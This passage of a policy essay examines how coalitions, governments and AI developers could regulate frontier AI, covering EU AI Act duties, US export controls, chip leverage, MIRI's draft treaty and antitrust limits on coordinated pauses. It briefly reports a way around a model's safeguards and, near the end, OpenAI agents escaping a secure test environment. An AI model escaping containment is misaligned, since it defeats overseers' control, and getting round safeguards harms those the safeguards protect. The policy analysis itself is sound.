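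Free downloads are even harder to regulate. If a company puts a model's files on an American server and people in Norway copy them, Norway can regulate those users and any Norwegian firm that hosts the files. It could also claim jurisdiction over the publisher on the basis of harmful effects in Norway, but it could collect a fine only if the publisher had assets there or in a country willing to help collect it.

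Members have their strongest claim in the third case, where the training takes place on a member's territory, even if the company never sells the model to anyone in the coalition. That member's officials can inspect the data centre and order the operator to stop the run without asking the company's home state, even if the engineers are in California. If the data centre's customer were a foreign government, immunity might protect it from a lawsuit, but the commercial operator would still have to obey local law.

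However, a developer could split one training run between data centres in several countries and keep each part below the threshold. A member could respond by counting the whole run, including the computing abroad, and requiring the data centre's operator to ask its customer for the total. This would probably be lawful, since part of the run takes place on the member's territory, but the member could not inspect the other data centres to check the figure. If it discovered the true total only after the developer had copied the finished model to the United States, it could fine the developer but could not make the American government delete the model.

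## How a coalition can influence outsiders through access to markets and computing

A coalition can set conditions on what an outside state's companies sell to coalition members or buy from them without that state's consent. Outsiders can refuse these conditions and give up access, whereas a state that refuses to meet an international obligation breaks international law. If Norway required tests before the sale of any frontier model, an American developer that skipped the tests and sold nothing in Norway would have done nothing wrong.

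How much pressure a coalition can put on an outsider depends on how much the outsider wants what the members control and whether it can get it elsewhere. A coalition might control access to its customers, to chips and rented computing, or to detailed safety information. It could also penalise trade in goods unrelated to AI.

### Selling models in the EU

The EU's AI Act already makes compliance a condition of market access, since Article 2 applies the Act to foreign developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The article also covers a foreign company's AI system if people use the system's output in the EU. A London recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants for an employer in Dublin can fall under the Act without selling any software in the EU.

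Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of the largest models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

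Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, even if only a small part of its turnover came from Europe.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 changes to the Act did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, but they postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission can therefore act now against the developer of a frontier model, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply to the London recruiter.

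The Act does not require approval before release, however, so the Commission may find a fault only after Europeans have started using the model.

### How the United States withdrew two models

A state can act much faster when it has jurisdiction over the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

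The two sides disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Both accounts are hard to check because the letter did not give details of the security concern.

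The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

The government had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The user sees the answer but never the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and earlier American rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on many of its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*,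 found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

The American officials did not need a treaty or another country's vote. The 20 governments behind the September call could not have imposed the same order on an American company, though they could have tried to keep its models out of their own markets. The order worked because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, people abroad could have kept using their copies.

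However, the episode is a poor example of how to make rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The AI Act is better in this respect, because a developer can read the computing threshold and its own duties before it starts training.

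A government with this power can also use it to obstruct a coalition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the US administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American developers might have to stay out of any market that requires testing by a foreign government.

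### Chips, rented computing and safety information

A few states also control the supply of advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Korean and American companies make most of the memory these processors need. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea joined a coalition, it could allow chip sales only to buyers that declared their large data centres and admitted inspectors.

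This pressure would build slowly, because a country could keep using the chips it already had. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing, but developers such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their models more efficient, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). An article in Just Security concludes that controls still add costs and delays, particularly for chip-making equipment, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Delay might be enough for a coalition that needs a few years to negotiate, but a coalition could not rely on controls to prevent a particular training run.

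Export controls also require suppliers to act together. If one supplier sells to a buyer that the others refuse, the buyer gets its chips and the others lose the sale. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws on that experience to examine whether controls on China are likely to be as potent as their advocates claim.

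Renting out computing gives a supplier more lasting control than selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once but a shipped chip is hard to take back. Members could require cloud companies to identify their customers, report large training runs and stop any that break the coalition's rules. This would affect developers who depend on data centres in member states, but it would have little effect on the largest American developers, who can train in the United States.

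Safety information is the weakest of these levers, because members would still want to warn outsiders about serious flaws. But members could offer full test reports to an outsider whose testing institute kept those reports secret and shared its own in return.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to combine common rules with trade limits on outsiders. It took effect in 1989, after at least 11 ratifications by parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Article 4 then restricted trade with non-parties in stages:

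- From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, from non-parties.
- From 1993, they also had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties.
- The article also provided for a ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

A country that stayed out could still make CFCs for its own market, but it lost foreign customers and suppliers as more states joined. The parties could continue to trade with a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the rules and had supplied the necessary data. The trade ban therefore targeted non-parties' conduct as well as their refusal to sign.

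In September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It now has 198 parties, including every UN member. Its bans on trade with non-parties probably helped, but they were not the only reason. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after that offer, so their decisions do not show what the bans would have achieved alone.

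### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus tested the effect of trade penalties separately in *Climate Clubs* (2015). His model divides the world into 15 regions. Members of a climate club charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the cost of facing the tariff, and joins if that would leave it better off.

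With no tariff, none of the 15 regions joined, whichever carbon price Nordhaus chose. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all of them. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. A penalty therefore works when it costs outsiders more than complying would, much as a large enough club good attracted every outsider in the earlier example of ten states.

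The tariff also makes the threat more credible. Members of many agreements hesitate to punish an outsider because doing so harms them too. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff benefits the members that impose it, since they collect revenue and pay foreign sellers less for imports. But the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to permit the penalty and forbid retaliation, but that change would itself need wide agreement.

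### Why AI is harder

Customs officers cannot stop a model file that thousands of people have already downloaded the way they can stop a refrigerator at a port. Every copy of a model works as well as the original, and using one does not use it up. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are one plausible chokepoint, because an ordinary user can store a model's files more easily than run a very large model at scale.

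An outsider can also gain a great deal from a model without exporting it. A government could use it for intelligence work, or a company to speed up its own research. The coalition could not take away those gains by refusing to buy the model. CFC producers had home markets too, but a CFC plant did not give its owner a strategic lead over other countries.

Suppose a country's exports to the coalition are worth 10% of its national output, and members impose a 3% tariff on them. If exporters absorb the whole tariff and sell as much as before, their loss equals only 0.3% of national output. A government might accept a testing rule to avoid that loss, but it would be unlikely to give up a frontier training programme that it considered essential to its security.

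### A plan led by the United States and China

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty that combines most of these levers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, first published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts work towards such AI, possibly for decades. Its training limits count the total number of computing operations:

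| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| New model, below 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

These limits are strict. The draft bans training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would have prohibited training it.

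The draft relies on tracking chips to enforce the limits. Parties would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, in declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10^24. A banned training run would therefore be impractically slow on a smaller, undeclared cluster.

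Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and rerun some of the work operators had reported. If a secret site were suspected, the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. The United States and China, the council's first members, would both have to agree to the decision, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft expects both countries to use anyway.

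The draft also bans research into more efficient training, to keep its training limits from becoming useless. It uses an estimate that the computing needed to produce the same abilities falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take one twenty-seventh as many, or less than 4 × 10^22. But compliance with the ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, since a small team can develop a new method without a large data centre.

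Under the draft, parties would influence non-parties first by setting conditions on their access to AI chips and computing. Parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties the chips or the equipment to make them. Non-parties could still rent computing in member states, but inspectors would monitor how they used it. MIRI also recommends banning imports of AI services from non-parties, and offering to give poorer states technical help and pay part of the monitoring costs if they join.

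If these measures failed, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a state that never joined. Such action would go beyond conditions on access, because the state could not avoid it by giving up trade. The draft justifies it as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. A non-party might also strike back, since only parties would have promised not to treat these strikes as aggression.

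### If the United States or China stays out

The draft assumes that the United States and China both lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Some parts of the plan depend on both governments much more than other parts do.

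| Part of the plan | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | American developers extend their lead | Chinese developers catch up and continue |
| Denial of chips | Mostly fails, because American companies design most AI chips | Slows China, which is building its own chip industry |
| Inspection inside member states | Still possible | Still possible |
| Tests before sale | Still possible, with a risk that Washington blocks access | Still possible for hosted models, but not for downloads |

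A coalition without the United States could in theory ask Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to stop supplying American companies. Taiwan and South Korea would almost certainly refuse, because they rely on American protection. If China stayed out, cutting off its supplies would be easier to organise, but it would look like the existing American controls with more countries behind them, and China would have little reason to see it as a safety measure open to all.

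The governing body would also need a new design. If only one of the Executive Council's two founding members took part, that government alone could appoint the director of the technical body and approve every inspection. Other states might accept joint control by two rivals, since each would watch the other, but they would have less reason to trust either one alone. A smaller coalition would do better with an independent secretariat and votes for all its members.

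MIRI argues that partial adoption can still work, because a coalition that controls chips and monitors large clusters can detect and disrupt dangerous projects. That argument holds if a smaller state stays out, but not for a coalition of middle powers, which would not control the chips. Such a coalition could keep the register of large clusters, domestic inspections and a rule on tests before sale. It should postpone the training ban until at least the United States, and probably China as well, had joined.

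### Retaliation, lost markets and fairness

Outsiders can retaliate, and the EU has already backed down once under such pressure. In 2011, the Court of Justice upheld the EU's charge on emissions from foreign airlines. The US Congress then passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. China reportedly held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The EU then suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents but kept it for flights within Europe. The dispute probably helped bring about the worldwide scheme for airline emissions that governments agreed on in 2016.

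AI rules could provoke a harsher response. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American companies. Members could promise to answer retaliation jointly and compensate whichever member suffered most. A 2023 EU law allows a common response to economic coercion. But a promise of solidarity is hard to keep when only one member's car industry is losing sales, so the coalition should agree on compensation before it adopts the rule.

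An outsider might also bring a case at the WTO, whose rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another's goods and services. The rules allow exceptions, for example to protect human life or essential security. A dispute over shrimp shows how a coalition could improve its chances. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the ban, partly because American officials had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed other methods of protecting turtles if they worked comparably well, while the United States continued to seek an agreement.

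An AI coalition could likewise accept any safety test that is as good as its own and offer talks to every affected state. A general tariff on an outsider's cars and wine would be much harder to defend than a safety test for its models, because the cars and wine pose no AI risk. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. This makes a legal challenge less threatening to the coalition, but also gives it less protection against unlawful retaliation.

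Developers may withhold products from a market rather than comply with its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Europeans may lose useful products in such cases, while the developer continues its work elsewhere. Other companies have adapted, as OpenAI did after Italy's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data in 2023. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and returned about four weeks later with changes. A developer is more likely to adapt if the market is large and the rule is cheap to comply with. Norway, with fewer than six million people, would have less influence alone than the EU, with 450 million.

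Fear of losing developers can also lead members to weaken their rules. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026 after companies complained about the burden and the lack of technical standards. The complaint about standards was reasonable, because companies cannot follow standards that have not been written. A coalition could limit this pressure by agreeing on a minimum that no member may lower alone. Members could still lower it together, so it would also help to require a public explanation for each change.

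Access conditions can also burden small states that never agreed to the rules. A large market's standards can become the norm elsewhere because a developer may prefer to build one version of a product. A Kenyan start-up would have to meet European requirements to sell in Europe, although Kenya had no vote on them. Denying chips to all non-parties would be harsher, since it could stop a Kenyan university from buying hardware for harmless medical research.

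The coalition could reply that its members are also harmed by models they had no vote on. That is a fair answer to states that have a frontier developer, but not to states that don't. The Montreal Protocol offers a better approach to the second group. It allows trade with non-parties that follow its rules and funds countries that cannot afford to comply. An AI coalition could pay to test models from poorer countries and let universities there buy small numbers of chips even if their countries don't join.

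## AI developers as the group that goes ahead

AI developers could adopt common rules without waiting for governments, and in September 2026 several of them said they wanted to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay on 12 September. By that evening, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed his call, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

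Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out a plan for evaluators, shared standards and international cooperation. The evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access so they could check a company's training as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would also agree on limits to the rate of progress. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

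A few companies can agree faster than states can, and they can stop their own training runs without a new law. But an agreement among developers lacks most of what holds an enhanced cooperation together.

| Element | EU procedure | Agreement among developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The Council authorises the group | Nobody authorises it, and competition law may forbid it |
| Enforcement | Court of Justice | No court, unless the companies sign a lawful contract |
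| Later entry | A right for any member state that meets the conditions | Whatever the founders decide |
| Exit | No procedure for leaving | At will, often by announcement |
| Those outside | Must not impede the group | Free to take its customers |

Rivals outside the group are the hardest problem. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said a refusal would show that they only wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that asked for them. But even a sincere company would risk losing customers and staff to rivals if it slowed down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

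### What developers have already signed

At a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks and the thresholds at which they would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had signed by February 2025.

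As written, this is close to a pause agreement, and unlike the Paris Call, it included a Chinese company. By early 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had kept the promise to publish a framework, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can rewrite its framework afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks for less, because its members share information without having to delay products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them and worrying new capabilities. A member that learns of an attack on a rival's model can protect its own before the attackers try the same method on it. This exchange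 is useful even if some developers stay out.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI differs from both because it is based on a law, the AI Act. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

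A signatory can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, and the Commission mainly checks whether it does so. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, is still subject to the Act and its fines, but it must show compliance in its own way and can expect more requests for information. The safety chapter also contains a rule similar to the Seoul promise, under which signatories may proceed with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office, so a regulator can question a weak threshold, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

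### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also restrain itself without any agreement. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that grouped models by their capabilities and set safeguards for each level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This promise was unilateral because it applied whatever other companies did.

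Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its stated reason was that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

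The argument about the effects of a lone pause is sound. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment that lapses under strong competition protects nobody when it is needed. The company said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, which had not happened. It seems to have made a unilateral promise expecting others to follow.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that developers' safety commitments in general were worthless. Many now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

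Anthropic could reply that it changed the policy openly, and that promising to lose the AI race would have been reckless and made nobody safer. This reply addresses the charge of bad faith better than it addresses unreliability. A company that wanted others to rely on its word could commit to giving, for example, a year's notice before weakening a safety commitment, or let an outside body veto the change. Participants in an enhanced cooperation are bound in a roughly similar way, since none of them can leave by giving notice.

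### "We will if the others do"

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors. In June 2026, the company wrote that, given a way to verify a pause, it expected to slow down or temporarily stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

OpenAI's charter contains another conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter gives no measurable test of when a project is close enough or safety-conscious enough.

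Suppose two developers each promise to pause if the other does. They keep their promises if both pause, but also if neither does, so the promises alone do not determine which will happen.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 6 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 | 2 |

This developer prefers a joint pause to any other outcome and fears only pausing alone. It should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to pause too. A conditional promise helps by making the rival more likely to pause, and reliable verification could remove the doubt about whether it will.

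If the payoff of 4 were 8 instead, the developer would do better by continuing whatever its rival did. It could make the same promise, wait for the rival to stop and then cheat. Verification would help only if the rival could detect the cheating quickly and resume its own work, or if cheating carried a penalty. An outsider cannot tell from the wording of the promise which kind of developer made it.

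Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators is better evidence of its intentions than its June promise, because the offer burdens the company now and would make cheating harder. In November, however, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while still favouring a slower pace. A rival deciding whether to rely on the June promise might reasonably wonder how much of it still holds.

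A conditional promise is therefore only part of a solution. States deal with the same problem by writing treaties that take effect only once a set number of them have ratified, so that no state is bound alone. Developers would likewise need a list of the companies that have to agree, a date on which they all stop, and someone to confirm that they have. Anthropic's essay says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Until companies settle those points, each can keep waiting for the others.

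### Why an agreement to delay a product is legally risky

Competition law treats agreements between rivals with suspicion because companies have often used them to raise prices or avoid having to improve. In the United States the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how it might apply to a joint pause:

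1. A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement. A company that stops on its own has not made one, so it runs little risk.
2. The court then asks what kind of agreement it is. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever the motive. These include agreements to limit output, and a pause is in form a promise by rivals not to develop or sell something.
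3. Even if the court does weigh the benefits, it may refuse to count safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.
4. If the companies lose, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials choose not to.

Felstead adds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notifications and penalties for defection, are also evidence of an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but rivals would have less reason to trust it.

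On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed an antitrust class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and a day later OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present these statements as an offer, an acceptance and proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

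The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They may find it hard to prove an agreement, since praising a rival's essay is not a promise to delay a model. But defending the case will take time and money, which may make the companies' lawyers more cautious about the next joint statement.

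In the EU, Article 101 TFEU prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development", which describes a pause almost exactly. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for taking part in such an agreement. A prohibited agreement is also void, so a developer that broke it would owe the others nothing.

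Article 101 has an exception, however, for agreements that meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Around 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement by manufacturers with more than 90% of European washing-machine sales to stop making the least energy-efficient models. Buyers would save on electricity, and power stations would pollute less. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause by AI developers resembles the washing-machine agreement if it keeps a dangerous model off the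 market, but it resembles the diesel agreement if it mainly spares the companies the expense of competing on safety.

### Safer cooperation, and permission for the rest

Competition law gives developers more room to work together on safety than to agree on a delay. Developers can usually compare test methods, warn each other of attacks and write technical standards without limiting what any of them sells. They further reduce the legal risk if they keep prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion, or if an independent body collects the information. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines fourteen forms of AI cooperation under Article 101 and suggests precautions where it finds a conflict. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that American developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an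 antitrust waiver suggests.

Uncertainty about competition law can still discourage developers from cooperating. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. Felstead thinks they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. In December 2024, the American competition authorities had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for views on a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

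The US government could give developers more certainty in several ways, most of which Felstead discusses.

| Route | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Explain how officials will judge safety agreements | Does not bind courts |
| Business review letter | Says whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a particular plan | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
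| Amended law on joint research | Guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses | Now excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Exemption like the one for cybersecurity | Protects companies that share information about AI risks | Would not cover a pause |
| Law requiring developers to stop at a threshold | Makes the pause a legal duty, so obeying it is not a conspiracy | Needs Congress |

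Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts whose replies appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

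The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would tend to keep its position. That is a good reason to leave the decision to a public authority, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because a proposal that benefits the company making it can still reduce a danger.

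Government permission would let someone outside the group examine a company agreement before it starts, which is part of what the Council's authorising decision does for an EU group. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts the principle, saying that no one lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. It asks for legal certainty for sharing threat information, test methods and lessons from incidents, but not for permission to delay products together.

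The White House has so far encouraged AI developers to agree on checks, but not on a delay. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force could make the audits mandatory but would not by itself permit a joint pause.

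### Proposals for coordinated pausing

The best-known appeal for a general pause was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in 2023, which asked all developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Felstead notes that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no developer paused. The letter gave companies no way to check on each other.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have proposed a narrower scheme. If testing shows that a model has a dangerous capability, its developer stops work on it. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models while researchers investigate the danger. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme is easier to defend than a general pause because it requires evidence of danger before work stops and sets conditions for resuming.

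The legal risk depends on who decides to pause. In the loosest version, each company decides for itself, under public pressure. Companies do sometimes pause alone. Fortune reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped a secure test environment. A formal agreement between companies to pause would do more but carries the highest legal risk. In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but warns that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. In the last version, a law requires the pause.

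Amodei's November essay also outlines a law that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is more promising than a waiver because a law could also apply to American developers that do not want to slow down.

### Three developers out of five

Suppose five companies lead the field. Developers A, B and C agree that once a model can do most of its developer's research without human help, they will not train it further or use it internally until outside evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards work. Developer D, an American company, and developer E, a Chinese one, refuse.

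A, B and C should seek permission before they sign anything. A letter from the Justice Department would reassure them about the department itself, but consumers and state governments could still sue. In Europe they would have to meet the four conditions of Article 101. The last condition would be easier to meet because D and E, the outsiders, would still be competing. A pause by all five would be more effective but harder to defend. A, B and C could strengthen their case by limiting the pause to models above the threshold and continuing to compete over everything else.

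Congress could instead order every American developer to stop at the threshold. A, B and C would then need no agreement, and D would have to stop too. A government willing to authorise a pause should therefore consider whether requiring one would be better.

If there is no such law, D could train a model past the threshold and then apply to join, which would hold the founders below a level D had already reached. The agreement should therefore require a newcomer to stop using any model above the threshold until the evaluators approve it. The founders should also publish their conditions and let an independent body decide on applications. Otherwise they could keep D out to damage its reputation, which would make the pause look more like a cartel.

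The outsiders limit how long the pause can last. Suppose D is four months behind the three and E is eight months behind. If the three resume once an outsider reaches the threshold, the pause lasts at most four months. Persuading D to join would extend that to eight. Amodei makes the same point about countries, writing that the lead of American companies over authoritarian states limits how far democracies can slow down. Four months might be enough to fix a known fault in a model's safeguards, but probably not to solve a general problem of control.

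States can set legal conditions on D's access to chips and cloud services, but the three cannot safely put similar pressure on D. If they asked chip makers or cloud companies not to supply D, they would be organising a boycott, which is at least as risky under competition law as the pause itself.

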